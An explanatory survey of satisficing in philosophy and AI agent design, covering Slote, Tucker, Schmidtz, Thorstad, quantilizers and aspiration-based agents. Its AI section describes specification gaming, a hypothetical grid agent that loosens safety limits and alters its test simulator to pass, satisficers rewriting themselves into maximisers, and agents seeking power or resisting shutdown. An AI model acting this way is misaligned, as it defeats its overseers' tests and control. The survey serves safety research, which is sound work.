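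- In satisficing, as Tucker uses the word, the agent aims at a certain amount of the good and not at the most it can get. It rejects the better option because the good-enough one gives it all it wants. This must be an ultimate aim. Someone who settles for adequate lunches in order to have the best possible life doesn't qualify.

The three changes to the payoff function fall on different sides of this line:

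| Change to the payoff | Why the agent passes up something better | Nearest category |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting search costs | Finding it would cost too much | Motivated submaximisation |
| Capping the payoff | It wants no more than the cap | Satisficing, if more would in fact be better |
| Ignoring small differences | It can't perceive them | Neither, since the agent is ignorant |
| Ignoring small differences | Securing them would cost too much | Motivated submaximisation |
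| Ignoring small differences | It doesn't care about them | Satisficing |

A person who needs nine paperclips and has no use for a tenth gives up nothing by stopping at nine. Tucker's satisficer, by contrast, declines an option that it accepts is better. Describing it therefore requires two functions, one for how good the options are and another for what the agent is trying to get. The capped payoff can only be the second function.

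Tucker finds that nearly all published defences of satisficing actually defend motivated submaximisation. They appeal to cases with no best option, special ties such as family, goods with no common measure, or constraints such as rights. These are reasons to accept less of something, not to want only a certain amount of it for its own sake.

### Two known offers

The hard case is one where no other reason favors the lesser option. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, imagines a house seller who receives simultaneous offers of $200,000 and $210,000. Both are satisfactory, and the seller prefers the larger. If the offers are otherwise alike, so that there is nothing left to search for or calculate, could the seller rationally take the $200,000?

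Michael Slote is the best-known defender of the view that it can be rational to choose less than the best. He presented it in a 1984 paper, *Satisficing Consequentialism*, and a 1989 book, *Beyond Optimizing*. In one of his examples, a house seller accepts a good price at once, although they could wait a few days for a higher one without losing or risking anything. The seller has moderate wants and isn't anxious about the sale. Slote also describes a woman who wants to be a really fine lawyer, like her mother, but has no wish to be the best lawyer she could possibly be. He denies that a rational person always needs a reason for choosing one thing over another, since someone can sensibly grab a blouse from the closet without being able to say why they took that one. In his Tanner Lectures, *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, he argued that one can deny, without confusion or contradiction,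 that rationality requires people to do the best they can for themselves.

Philip Pettit replied to Slote in the same 1984 exchange. He argued, and Schmidtz repeats, that whatever makes the $210,000 offer better is also a reason to take it, and by assumption the seller has no reason against it. The fact that $200,000 is satisfactory is not a reason to choose it over $210,000, because $210,000 is satisfactory too.

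Schmidtz accepts the blouse example but not the conclusion Slote draws from it. A commuter who is late for a train has a good reason to choose a blouse on impulse. That doesn't make it rational for her to look at two blouses, recognise that one is clearly better, and deliberately put on the other.

Slote's house seller looks reasonable partly because waiting for a better offer is normally risky, and Schmidtz doubts that people's intuitions adjust when Slote stipulates that there is no risk. Thorstad similarly objects that a seller with no use for the extra money could give it to charity. If the seller thinks the buyer would make better use of it, leaving it with the buyer isn't a failure to maximise value.

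Slote may also be closer to Pettit than he appears. On Tucker's reading, Slote's moderate person has a standing reason to take the best option, which the fact that they don't need any more can outweigh. That would be a competing reason, and the moderate person would be a motivated submaximiser. (Slote later changed his views.)

Tucker offers a defence that doesn't depend on a competing reason. Pettit's argument requires two premises:

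- If one option is better than another, the agent has some reason to choose it.
- An agent with such a reason may choose the worse option only if it has a competing reason.

Tucker accepts the first and rejects the second, because he thinks a reason can justify a choice without requiring it. The pain of an operation requires a patient to refuse it unless something, such as saving the patient's life, counts in its favour. The benefit of a snack justifies eating it, but it may not be a mistake to decline. Tucker suggests that well-being provides both kinds of reason. Until a person is well off, they are required to take each available improvement, other things being equal. After that, improvements are optional. On this view, someone who could have 9,000,001 units of well-being may settle for 9,000,000.

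He gives a related answer to the objection that satisficers frustrate their own aims. Taking the 9,000,000 would frustrate the aim of having as much as possible, but it fully achieves the aim of having at least 9,000,000.

This example seems easier than it is because only one unit is at stake. On Tucker's principle, the same person could also turn down 90 million. The principle also has an abrupt boundary. If 100 units count as being well off, a person with 99 must accept one more, while a person with 100 may refuse a thousand. This is odd, but it doesn't refute Tucker. He claims only a stalemate, in which the main objections to satisficing fail but nobody has produced a positive argument for it. The seller therefore has very little reason to forgo $10,000.

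The essay *We Are Optimizers* is less favourable to satisficing. It distinguishes a satisficer who stops searching to save time for other purposes from a "genuine" one, who would stop even with no other use for the time. It objects that the standard arguments for genuine satisficing don't produce a choice that is both clearly justified and less than the best.

### Local and global goals

Although Schmidtz rejects the $200,000, he defends satisficing as a way of searching and denies that it is a disguised form of maximising. The two methods use different stopping rules. Suppose an agent in the running example, with a cost of 0.02 per draw, holds an offer of 0.85. A satisficer with a level of 0.8 stops because 0.85 is good enough, and a maximiser stops because another draw would cost more than its expected gain. The maximiser needs to know the cost and the probabilities, which the satisficer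 can ignore.

Schmidtz explains when the satisficer's rule is rational by distinguishing local from global goals. A local goal concerns one part of life, such as a house or a career. The global goal is for life as a whole to go as well as possible. Looking for the best house takes time and energy away from everything else, so a person with a global goal has to limit the search. They can set a deadline and take the best house found by then, or decide what would be good enough and stop when they find it.

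Before looking at any houses, the philosopher Jay Rosenberg listed the features he wanted and resolved to take the first house with at least 85% of them. The first one he saw scored 85%, and he bought it. Schmidtz suspects that this method works best for people who know exactly what they want, and that a deadline is better for people who don't. He also thinks a disposition to be content has practical advantages, because someone who moved every month to a slightly better house would keep paying the costs of moving and never enjoy the benefits.

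Satisficing is valuable here only because it serves the global goal. Of the three claims about satisficing, Schmidtz supports the policy claim but does not support the idea that meeting an aspiration level is itself the standard of rationality.

However, a global best doesn't always exist. Schmidtz borrows an example from John Pollock in which an immortal person owns a bottle of wine that improves so fast that waiting another day is always worthwhile. Any day the person chooses is worse than the next, but never drinking the wine is worse still. The agent in the running example has the same problem when draws are free. Roy Sorensen argued in 2006 that any choice in such a case is irrational. Schmidtz had already offered a way to avoid this conclusion by separating the question of whether to pick a day from the question of which day to pick. Picking some day is rational because it is better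 than waiting forever, even though no particular day can be defended against the day after. The agent with free draws could likewise decide to stop after 100, for an average offer of 0.99, without showing that 100 is better than 101.

### Moral permission

In his 1984 paper, Slote also applied satisficing to morality, proposing that an act is right if its consequences are good enough. The theory is appealing because, if morality always required the best possible outcome, going to the cinema would be wrong whenever the ticket money could do more good elsewhere.

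Ben Bradley objected in 2006 that satisficing theories permit people to make things worse for no reason. Suppose saving eight people out of ten counts as good enough, and all ten are on their way to safety in lifeboats. Someone who sinks a boat with two people aboard still leaves a good-enough outcome, so a satisficing theory permits the sinking.

A moral theory can avoid this by limiting how much effort or sacrifice it demands and requiring the best outcome achievable within that limit. Sinking the boat takes more effort than leaving it alone, so the theory would forbid it. But the permission to do less than the best then depends on the burden to the agent, so it is a form of motivated submaximisation. Taking the better of two offers puts no such burden on the seller. Someone can therefore accept satisficing in morality and reject it as an account of rational self-interest, a position James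 Dreier summed up in the title of a 2004 chapter, *Why Ethical Satisficing Makes Sense and Rational Satisficing Doesn't*.

Tucker replies to Bradley that the satisficer does act for a reason. The 9,000,000 units of well-being are a reason to choose the option that contains them, and a reason to choose one option is a reason to reject the others. He compares this with a choice between giving 50 units of well-being to Joe or to Jack. The gain of 50 units justifies helping Joe, and so justifies not helping Jack, but it would have justified helping Jack instead just as well.

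The disagreement is about whether a reason for an option has to favour it over the alternative. Pettit and Schmidtz assume it does, while Tucker assumes it need not. Tucker's view looks much less attractive in the lifeboat case. The eight survivors would have lived anyway, and it is hard to believe that their survival could justify drowning the other two. A defender of moral satisficing would need a separate rule against causing harm. The seller who takes $200,000 harms nobody else, so Bradley's objection is weaker against satisficing as a view about rational self-interest.

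### Ends that call only for an acceptable result

Tenenbaum agrees that it would be irrational to take the lower of two simultaneous offers. He also sets aside any satisficing rule that is correct only because following it maximises expected payoff. He argues that satisficing is still part of rationality because of the kinds of ends people have. In *Precis of rational powers in action*, a summary of his 2020 book, he describes many of these as long-term ends that do not fully specify what counts as achieving them.

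His example is Mary, who wants to run a marathon and also likes to sing. At any moment she would rather sing for another second than go out for a run, and one second makes no significant difference to her training. But if she always acts on that preference, she will never be fit to run the marathon, which she regards as unacceptable, even though there may be no particular second at which she went wrong.

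Tenenbaum therefore judges Mary both at each moment and over the whole period. At each moment, she may do what she most prefers or train instead. Over the whole period, she must have chosen to train often enough. Training every waking hour would also be a failure, since she would never sing.

Tenenbaum argues that someone who wants both to run marathons and to sing can't settle the balance by maximising, because neither end determines how many hours of singing a faster marathon is worth. She can instead revise her ends so that they are compatible, for instance to finishing one marathon and singing for a few hours a week, and then take the means to both. A maximiser might answer that asking her enough questions about hypothetical trade-offs would reveal a complete ranking of her options. Tenenbaum doubts that being able to construct such a ranking shows much about what rationality requires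 of her.

In a puzzle devised by Warren Quinn, a person wears a device that delivers an electric shock, at first too weak to feel. They can repeatedly raise the setting by an imperceptible amount and receive $100,000 each time. Each increase seems worth taking, but after enough of them the person is in unbearable pain and would gladly return all the money to go back to the start. The conflict is sharper here than for the agent with an indifference threshold, because that agent slid from 10 to 4 through swaps it didn't mind, whereas this person prefers every step. Whatever setting they choose, there is another they would prefer, so they can't maximise.

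Tenenbaum answers that the person should stop at a setting that is good enough. Andreou (2023), in *Instrumental rationality and proceeding acceptably over time*, agrees that maximising is impossible here but thinks this answer is too permissive. Stopping at setting 0 seems irrational if the person regards it as satisfactory but regards stopping at setting 20, with $2 million, as great. Andreou proposes that when every option is worse than some other, an acceptable one must fall squarely within the highest category available. A bad option is therefore acceptable if the only categories are "bad" and "terrible", but a satisfactory option is not acceptable if the categories are "satisfactory" and "good".

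This seems an improvement, and it brings back much of maximising, since the person has to aim for the top category even though nothing within it is best. It also makes the rationality of a choice depend on how finely the person sorts the options. Someone who divides "great" into "great" and "superb" has fewer acceptable options.

Andreou also questions whether someone like Mary can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. An action in progress at a given moment extends beyond that moment, so a person who spends years failing to write a book may be frittering their life away on a given afternoon, even if no single thing they do that afternoon rules out finishing it.

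### Comparing an option with its own costs

Stirling, Goodrich and Packard (2002), in *Satisficing Equilibria*, keep the word "satisficing" but drop the aspiration level. They regard such levels as arbitrary and argue that finding a good one may require the agent to identify the best option, which satisficing was supposed to avoid.

Instead, they compare each option's benefits with its own costs. An option is satisficing if it meets two conditions:

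- Its benefits are at least as great as its costs.
- No other option offers more benefit without costing more, or costs less without offering less benefit.

Suppose a firm can buy one of four machines, with benefits and costs in thousands of pounds:

| Machine | Benefit | Cost | Satisficing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | Yes |
| B | 6 | 1 | Yes |
| C | 5 | 2 | No, because B offers more for less |
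| D | 12 | 13 | No, because it costs more than it is worth |

A maximiser would buy A, which has the largest surplus. Stirling and his co-authors also allow B, which might suit a firm with a tight budget. The costs here are those of the option itself and don't include the effort of searching or thinking.

Their definition does not help the seller who wants to take $200,000. Neither offer costs the seller more than the other, so the second condition rules out the lower one. Without that condition, both offers would qualify.

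Whether an option passes under this method can still depend on the other options. Stirling and colleagues put benefits and costs on a common scale by dividing one unit of each among the options. If the firm does this by simple proportion, machine A has 30% of the total benefit and 20% of the total cost, and passes. Without D, which the firm was never going to buy, A has 48% of the benefit but 57% of the cost, and fails. An agent that can measure benefits and costs directly in pounds would do better to skip this rescaling.

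### Judging the choice and the procedure separately

A satisficing procedure can seem rational even when the choice it leads to does not. Thorstad imagines someone who needs a hotel room for a conference and will take the first one that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and offers breakfast. They reject an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and end up with a barely adequate one at the top of their price range.

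Thorstad calls this the problem of rational irrationality and counts it as one of two paradoxes of bounded rationality, along with the regress of deciding how to decide. The economist Frank Knight accepted the conclusion in 1921, writing that when the effort of deliberating outweighs its benefit, the rational thing is to be irrational. Most later writers have tried to avoid this conclusion in one of two ways.

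On one view, a choice is rational if a rational procedure produced it. Simon held this view, but Thorstad thinks it hides real mistakes. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. They may have been right not to check, because overriding every quick answer would take far too much effort. If so, Simon's view counts their answer as rational, even though their reasoning was bad and the answer was wrong.

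The other approach is to lower the standard, so that any good-enough choice is rational. Thorstad objects that people who learn that they booked the wrong room or borrowed too much usually want to change their decision rather than insist that it was good enough. He also doesn't think that lowering the standard ends the regress. Jon Elster proposed that an agent should at some point stop deliberating and satisfice, but the agent still needs a way to set its aspiration level.

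Thorstad proposes judging the decision procedure and the resulting choice separately, and requiring the best at each level. Suppose that satisficing finds a room worth 80 on average and takes effort worth 2, while comparing every room finds one worth 90 and takes effort worth 20. Satisficing is the rational procedure because it nets 78, while comparing nets 70. If it leads someone to book a room worth 75 when they could have booked one worth 90, the booking is still irrational, because the effort of deciding counts against the procedure, not the room. The paradox disappears because the person is rational in one respect and irrational in another.

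He adds that the procedure often deserves at least as much scrutiny as the choice. His example is a mother who takes out a loan she can't repay because urgent problems at work and at home occupy all her attention, and her family is evicted. Borrowing was irrational, and her family can blame her for it, but she allocated her attention as well as she could. Someone who believes that society owes housing only to people whose own irrational choices didn't make them homeless would have to decide whether to judge her by the loan or by how she allocated her attention.

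This approach gives the hotel guest little extra guidance. The guest has to accept some bad bookings, because correcting them would mean giving up the procedure that makes satisficing worthwhile. The approach also assumes that each level has a maximising standard, which Tucker's satisficer would dispute.

Thorstad's answer to the regress is more useful. An agent faces only the first few levels of decision, because it can't act on considerations at higher levels, and each level is a separate problem with its own solution. So in the running example, with a cost of 0.02 per draw, an agent that sets its aspiration level at 0.8 has chosen correctly, whether it calculated the number or guessed it.

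## Satisficing as a design for AI agents: open choices and self-modification

The debate about choosing less than the best assumes that the agent's payoff function is correct. But an AI agent's payoff function usually only approximates what its developers want, and the options that score highest are often those where the approximation fails. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists some examples. An agent trained to score points in a boat-racing game kept circling one spot to collect the same boost and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that evolved to move fast grew long legs and fell over.

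These failures were harmless, but a more capable agent could do a lot of harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its payoff rises when there are fewer outages and when its code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. An agent that made random changes would be much less dangerous, because it would rarely get any code accepted.

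Developers could rule out that particular trick, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many others to list. They prove a lower limit on how many bits of information about the designer's preferences a payoff function must contain if maximising it is to be safe:

(1/p) × [s log₂(s/b) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − b))]

Here s is the lowest true payoff that counts as safe, b is roughly what a perfect maximiser of an arbitrary goal would achieve, and p is a capable agent's highest chance of bringing about any one outcome it aims at. With s = 0.5, b = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the limit is about 2.3 million bits. Marklund and colleagues expect realistic figures to be astronomically larger. But their main theorem treats the payoffs of different outcomes as independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad can infer nothing about the next. An extension lets the agent generalise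 within groups of similar outcomes, though not between groups. Real preferences are probably more regular than that, and so easier to convey.

An agent that stops searching once it finds a good enough option has less reason to look for such tricks. Armstrong accepted that this makes satisficers attractive, but raised two objections.

### Many acceptable options

In one of Armstrong's examples, an agent needs an expected payoff of 0.5 and can get it by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. The agent could press the button and stop, or it could first send out a second agent to turn the universe into cream cheese and then press the button. Both plans are good enough, so the aspiration level gives the agent no reason to prefer either.

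Simon's satisficer takes the first acceptable option it finds, so we can predict its choice only if we know the order in which it searches. A maximiser's choice depends on that order only when two options tie for best, which is rare. A house seller's offers come from buyers and are mostly ordinary, but an AI agent generates its own options, and a powerful search program may come up with a strange one first.

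A satisficer won't necessarily do the minimum necessary, as people tend to imagine, because the aspiration level doesn't define "minimum". Developers could tell the agent to choose the acceptable plan that takes the least time or energy, but then it would be minimising something, and the quickest plan might be drastic.

### The self-modification argument

Armstrong's second objection, in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, concerns agents that can rewrite their own programs. If U is the payoff, then in general

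E[U, if a maximiser of U exists] ≥ E[U, if a satisficer of U exists]

because the maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected U and the satisficer sometimes doesn't. (An exception is a world where others punish maximisers.) Suppose a satisficer has a complicated plan for reaching its target. If rewriting itself is simple, it may find it easier to become a maximiser and leave the planning to its new self.

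A commenter on the post gave a case in which the satisficer has to change. An agent with a target of 9 expected paperclips is about to appear on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If the agent loses, it gets 8 paperclips. If it wins, it can take 9 paperclips or turn them down and get 10.

| | Loses the toss | Wins the toss | Expected paperclips | Expected payoff if each outcome is capped at 9 |
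|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays a satisficer | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Becomes a maximiser | 8 | 10 | 9 | 8.5 |

After winning the toss, the agent takes the 9 paperclips because they meet its target. Before the toss, it can foresee this choice and that its expected total will be only 8.5. Becoming a maximiser raises the expected total to 9, so the agent rewrites itself.

The example depends on the agent judging one move at a time. An agent that committed to a whole plan in advance could decide to turn down the 9 without rewriting anything. Armstrong concluded that such an agent already behaves like a maximiser. That is true here only because a single plan reaches the target. If the target were 8.7, the agent could plan to turn down the 9 with probability 0.4, and if it were 8.5, the agent could take the 9. Another commenter made the similar point that when several plans are good enough, an agent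 that chooses whole plans can still use its original rule for breaking ties.

A satisficer that already expects to reach its target doesn't need to become a maximiser, but it has no reason not to, since becoming one is also good enough. The second objection therefore reduces to the first. Adding a rule that the agent's expected payoff must never fall below the target doesn't help. Armstrong pointed out that the agent could obey this rule by blinding itself or switching itself off once it reached the target, so that it could never receive bad news.

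### Writing satisfaction into the payoff

One critic of the post replied that Armstrong had given the satisficer a maximiser's payoff function, in which 10 paperclips are better than 9, and then added contentment as an outside restriction, which the agent would naturally try to remove. The critic proposed a payoff that rises with the expected number of paperclips and stays at 9 once that number reaches 9. An agent with this payoff would supposedly not care whether it was a satisficer or a maximiser.

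This version fails on the game show because it caps the average. Before the toss, the agent still values staying as it is at 8.5 and becoming a maximiser at 9. The reply works if the cap applies to each outcome instead. Ten paperclips then count as 9, and the agent gains nothing by changing, as the last column of the table shows.

An agent that caps the value it assigns to each outcome may even have a reason to avoid creating a paperclip maximiser, because the maximiser would trade a guaranteed 20 paperclips for a 90% chance of an astronomical number, a gamble the capped agent would refuse.

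Armstrong replied that the critic's agent is already a maximiser, with a payoff that stops rising, and that the rest of the dispute is about words. He seems right about the logic, but the choice between the two definitions has practical consequences. Capping each outcome removes the incentive on the game show, but it leaves the incentive to pursue certainty and doesn't stop the agent from building a maximiser of the capped payoff.

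In 2017 Armstrong described a kind of agent that isn't a maximiser in the usual sense and has no reason to become one. It wants its *expected* payoff to be neither too low nor too high. Suppose it wants an expected total as close as possible to 9 paperclips, and its machine can make either 18 or none. It should toss a fair coin to decide. If it turned itself into a paperclip maximiser, it would make 18 and miss the target by 9. After the toss its expected total will be 0 or 18, so it may want to bind itself beforehand to accept the result, but that is not maximising. The upper limit is essential, because 18 would satisfy an agent that wanted *at least* 9.

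### Whether satisficers seek power

A satisficer that never rewrites itself might still resist shutdown or gather resources. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove a general result about such behavior and introduce it with an example from the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man can go left and die at once, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple.

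Suppose the three outcomes have payoffs of 10, 5 and 0, in any of the six possible orders. A maximiser takes the outcome worth 10. A satisficer with an aspiration level of 5 picks at random between the two outcomes that reach it.

| Payoff of dying | Number of orders | Maximiser survives | Satisficer survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
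| Average | | 67% | 67% |

On average, both agents survive two-thirds of the time, as would an agent that picked one of the three outcomes at random, because survival leads to two outcomes and death leads to one. If staying switched on led to 99 outcomes and shutting down led to one, the average would be 99%.

Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule retargetable if, whenever a payoff function leads the agent to choose from the smaller of two sets of outcomes, swapping some payoffs between outcomes would lead it to choose from the larger. They prove that an agent with such a rule favours the larger set under most rearrangements of any payoff function. By "power" they mean, roughly, the ability to reach many different outcomes. Many decision rules are retargetable, including satisficing with a random choice among the acceptable outcomes.

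The theorem counts all rearrangements of the payoffs equally, but developers don't assign payoffs at random. The theorem also depends on how the satisficer makes its open choice. In the Pac-Man example, dying is worth at least 5 in four of the six orders, so an agent that always shuts down when that is good enough would die in those four and survive in the other two. Its rule isn't retargetable towards survival, so the theorem doesn't apply. Armstrong's first objection is therefore the more fundamental one. If developers can specify how the agent chooses among acceptable options, they may be able to avoid the other problems too.

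### Quantilizers

One way to settle the choice is to have the agent choose roughly as a person would. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a design summarised in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer starts from a base distribution γ, such as the probability that a person would take each action. It ranks the actions by expected payoff, keeps the best fraction q of the distribution, and picks at random from what is left. At q = 1 it imitates γ, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser over the actions that γ allows.

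The design limits expected harm even if nobody knows which actions are harmful:

1. The base distribution takes action a with probability γ(a).
2. The quantilizer discards all but a fraction q of the distribution and scales up the rest so that the probabilities add up to 1. The probability of action a is then at most γ(a)/q.
3. Let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which is never negative. The quantilizer's expected harm is at most Σ c(a)γ(a)/q, which is 1/q times the expected harm of the base distribution.

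Suppose an agent trades shares and its payoff is profit. Of the trades people make, 90% are ordinary and earn 0.5, 9.9% are skilful and earn 1, and 0.1% manipulate the market. The manipulative trades earn 2 but do damage worth 10, which the payoff function leaves out.

| Fraction q | Chance of manipulation | Expected profit | Expected damage | Profit minus damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.1% | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.54 |
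| 0.1 | 1% | 1.01 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 1.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 2 | 10 | −8 |

The damage is exactly 1/q times its original level in every row, because manipulation is the most profitable kind of trade. At q = 0.1 the agent does much better than the people it learned from. But its developers see only the profit column, which keeps rising as q falls. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this danger, in which lowering q seems to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly without warning.

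Simon's satisficer is a quantilizer if it draws actions at random from γ and takes the first that reaches its aspiration level. Its q is the share of γ that reaches the level. In the running example, an agent with a level of 0.9 is a quantilizer with q = 0.1. If only one action in a million reached the level, q would be a millionth and expected harm could be a million times that of the base distribution. We can therefore infer little about safety from an aspiration level unless we know how common acceptable actions are.

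The guarantee also requires that c is never negative, meaning that no action has hidden benefits. Otherwise, hidden benefits can cancel out hidden harms in the average. If half of the base distribution's actions do 1,000 units of good that the payoff function omits, and half do 1,000 units of harm that it omits, the average is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might keep only the harmful half. Carey proves that a quantilizer gives the best guarantee when there is a ceiling on what the payoff function omits. If there is a floor but no ceiling, either imitation or maximising gives a better guarantee. If there is neither a floor nor a ceiling, only imitation gives any guarantee.

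The bound also applies only to a single decision. With q = 0.1, a quantilizer that makes two decisions can be 100 times as likely as the base distribution to take a particular pair of actions, and over six decisions the factor is a million. This matters if the harm comes from the combination, such as a series of small trades that together cause a crash. If the harms of separate decisions add up, the factor stays at 10. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* uses an assumption of this kind to extend quantilizers to sequences of decisions, and gives a polynomial-time method of computing the policy.

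MIRI suggested that quantilizers might escape Armstrong's second objection. If the base distribution gives a one in a billion chance of handing the decision to a maximiser, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so with probability at most one in 10 million. But *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to remain one when it improves itself or builds other agents. The two claims are compatible because the bound protects against actions that people almost never take, while programmers routinely rewrite programs to make them perform better.

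The result about power also applies to some quantilizers. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), proves it for quantilizers whose base distribution makes every option equally likely. It conjectures that the result also holds if each option in the larger set is at least as likely as each option in the smaller one. A distribution based on human behaviour needn't meet that condition, since people very rarely try to seize control of resources on a large scale.

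Carey tested quantilizers on three games with deliberately flawed payoffs. In one, a simulated hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, although the aim was to keep hopping and cover distance. In another, a pinball player could run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The maximisers exploited the flaw in all three games and did worse than the quantilizers. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theoretical guarantee held only in pinball, one of the games where imitation did better, so it was a poor predictor of where quantilizers would help.

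### Aspiration-based agents

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, settle the open choice differently. Their agent's task is to make its expected total fall inside a target set. The total can have several components, which the agent never combines into a single score. For example, an instruction to buy ten pieces of fruit for at most €1 each is a set of acceptable combinations of apples, oranges and money spent.

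The agent needs a model of its environment that gives the probability of each result of each action. From this it works out which expected totals it can still reach from each state. It then passes its target along as it acts:

1. In a given state, the agent picks some candidate actions and gives each a target that is achievable after that action.
2. It assigns probabilities to the candidates so that the average of their targets lies inside the state's target, and draws one at random.
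3. It acts and sees which state follows. It gives that state a new target, chosen so that the average over all the states that might have followed lies inside the action's target.
4. It repeats these steps until the task ends.

Suppose a shop's agent should obtain an expected total of 9 to 11 crates from two suppliers. The first delivers either 8 crates or none, with equal probability. The second can then supply any expected number from 0 to 10. Ordering from the first supplier therefore makes any expected total from 4 to 14 possible. The middle of the target, 10, is 60% of the way along that range, so the method centers the next target 60% of the way from 0 to 10, at 6. Whether or not the first delivery arrives, the agent then aims for an expected 5 to 7 more crates. Its expected total is 13 to 15 if the first delivery arrives and 5 to 7 if it doesn't, which averages 9 to 11.

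Now suppose the second supplier sells only lots of 0, 4 or 10 crates, so no single lot is between 5 and 7. If the agent would like to order 4, for whatever reason, it can do so with a probability of up to 5/6 if it orders 10 the rest of the time. At 5/6, the average order is 5 crates.

Dima and colleagues prove that the agent's expected total falls within the target if the target is achievable and the model is correct. They assume a finite environment in which no state recurs. The number of steps needed to prepare for a task is proportional to the number of possible transitions between states, so the method can handle fairly large problems.

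The guarantee covers only averages. When the second supplier sells only fixed lots, a single run can leave the shop with 4 crates or with 18. If that supplier sold any number of crates up to 10, the same general scheme would allow the agent to order 2 more crates after a successful delivery and 10 after a failed one, for a total of exactly 10 each time. An agent told to keep a flat at an average of 20°C could meet that target by tossing a coin to choose between 0°C and 40°C. The target therefore doesn't rule out extreme behaviour, and the agent needs further criteria for choosing among the ways of meeting it.

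Dima and colleagues propose several safety criteria. The agent can prefer actions that keep the variance of the total low, or that stay close to a default policy learned from people. It can also avoid states with a high "disordering potential", from which it could make the future very unpredictable if it malfunctioned or tried to. They advise against minimising any of these, since a safety criterion can be as flawed as a payoff function. They suggest that the agent should choose partly at random, giving safer actions a higher probability. It can do so because it only has to meet a target, whereas a maximiser usually has only one best policy.

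A target with an upper limit also answers the self-modification argument in its original form. In the shop example, a maximiser of crates would expect 14, which is outside the target. If the target has no upper limit below the highest possible total, the agent starts as a satisficer, but even then the targets it passes on may later fall short of the maximum. The target doesn't prevent the agent from building a maximiser of something else that happens to deliver 10 crates, so the safety criteria would have to rule that out.

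### The cost in performance

Google DeepMind rejected satisficers and quantilizers in its safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). It argued that they restrict an agent's planning on every task, dangerous or not, and so would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. It preferred to limit how far ahead an agent optimises. For example, a coding agent that writes its own tests and then the code could earn a high reward by writing easy tests. Developers can prevent this by training the two stages separately and rewarding the tests only if an overseer thinks they look useful. Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2025 that this can work in language-model agents. DeepMind noted that researchers hadn't tried most of the other ways of limiting optimisation in frontier systems.

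Other researchers think some limit is unavoidable. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that strong optimisation of an imperfect objective fails by default, and that limiting the optimisation contains the risk. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however little information about the designer's preferences gets through, some payoff function and some degree of optimisation do better than the best policy that ignores both those preferences and the environment. In their model the agent maximises its payoff minus a penalty for departing from a safe default, as in Ortega and Braun's rule for deliberation that uses resources. The trading agent also does best at a moderate q. The theorem doesn't identify the best degree of optimisation, and Marklund and colleagues agree with DeepMind that such limits sacrifice some of what the agent could achieve.

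Developers already apply limits of this sort, often by penalising a language model for moving too far from its original version during training or by stopping the training early. SITAlign also uses thresholds, although it still maximises its main score. Turning a language model into a true quantilizer is harder, and how to train one is an open problem, according to a comment on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought.

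How much a limit reduces performance depends on the task, and DeepMind gives no measurements. In the running example, the loss is small: a quantilizer with q = 0.1 averages 0.95 when the best possible offer is 1. The loss is far greater when the agent has to do something that people can hardly do, because the bound that makes a quantilizer safe applies to good actions as well as bad ones. If a person has a one in a billion chance of finding the right design for a drug, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that copies people's choices has at most a one in 10 million chance.

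## Evidence on how people, programs and language models stop searching

A developer who builds a satisficer can read its stopping rule in the code. Observers have to use behaviour to infer the rules that people follow or that language models learn in training, and several rules often fit the same choices.

### Choices that fit more than one rule

Suppose a shopper always looks at coats in the order A, B, C, D and finds only B and D acceptable. Each shop stocks some of the four. The shopper buys the first acceptable coat, or the last one they looked at if none is acceptable. If a shop has A, B and D, they buy B. If it has A, C and D, they buy D, and if it has only A and C, they buy C.

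A maximiser who prefers B to D, D to C, and C to A would buy the same coat in every shop, and so would one who thinks B and D equally good and A and C equally bad, and who settles ties by position. Someone with a complete record of the purchases couldn't tell these three shoppers apart.

If the order of search varies and nobody records it, the purchases are even less informative, because any coat the shopper buys might have been the first acceptable one they saw. The economist Mark Dean (2017) concludes in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data* that choices alone can't be used to test satisficing.

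If an observer knows which options a satisficing agent looked at and in what order, then according to Dean, the agent should choose the last option it looked at, unless it looked at all of them, and the value of the best option so far should predict whether it keeps looking. Bhardwaj and Chatterjee use a related idea for sequences, calling an opening run of options sufficient if the agent makes the same choice whatever comes next. In the running example, an agent with an aspiration level of 0.7 that sees 0.42 and then 0.71 takes the 0.71, whatever offers follow. An agent that always looks at four offers and takes the best would switch if the fourth were 0.86.

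Two other kinds of data are the choices an agent would have made if interrupted, and how hard each option is to judge. (The used-car dealers described earlier were unusually easy to study because they published every interim price.)

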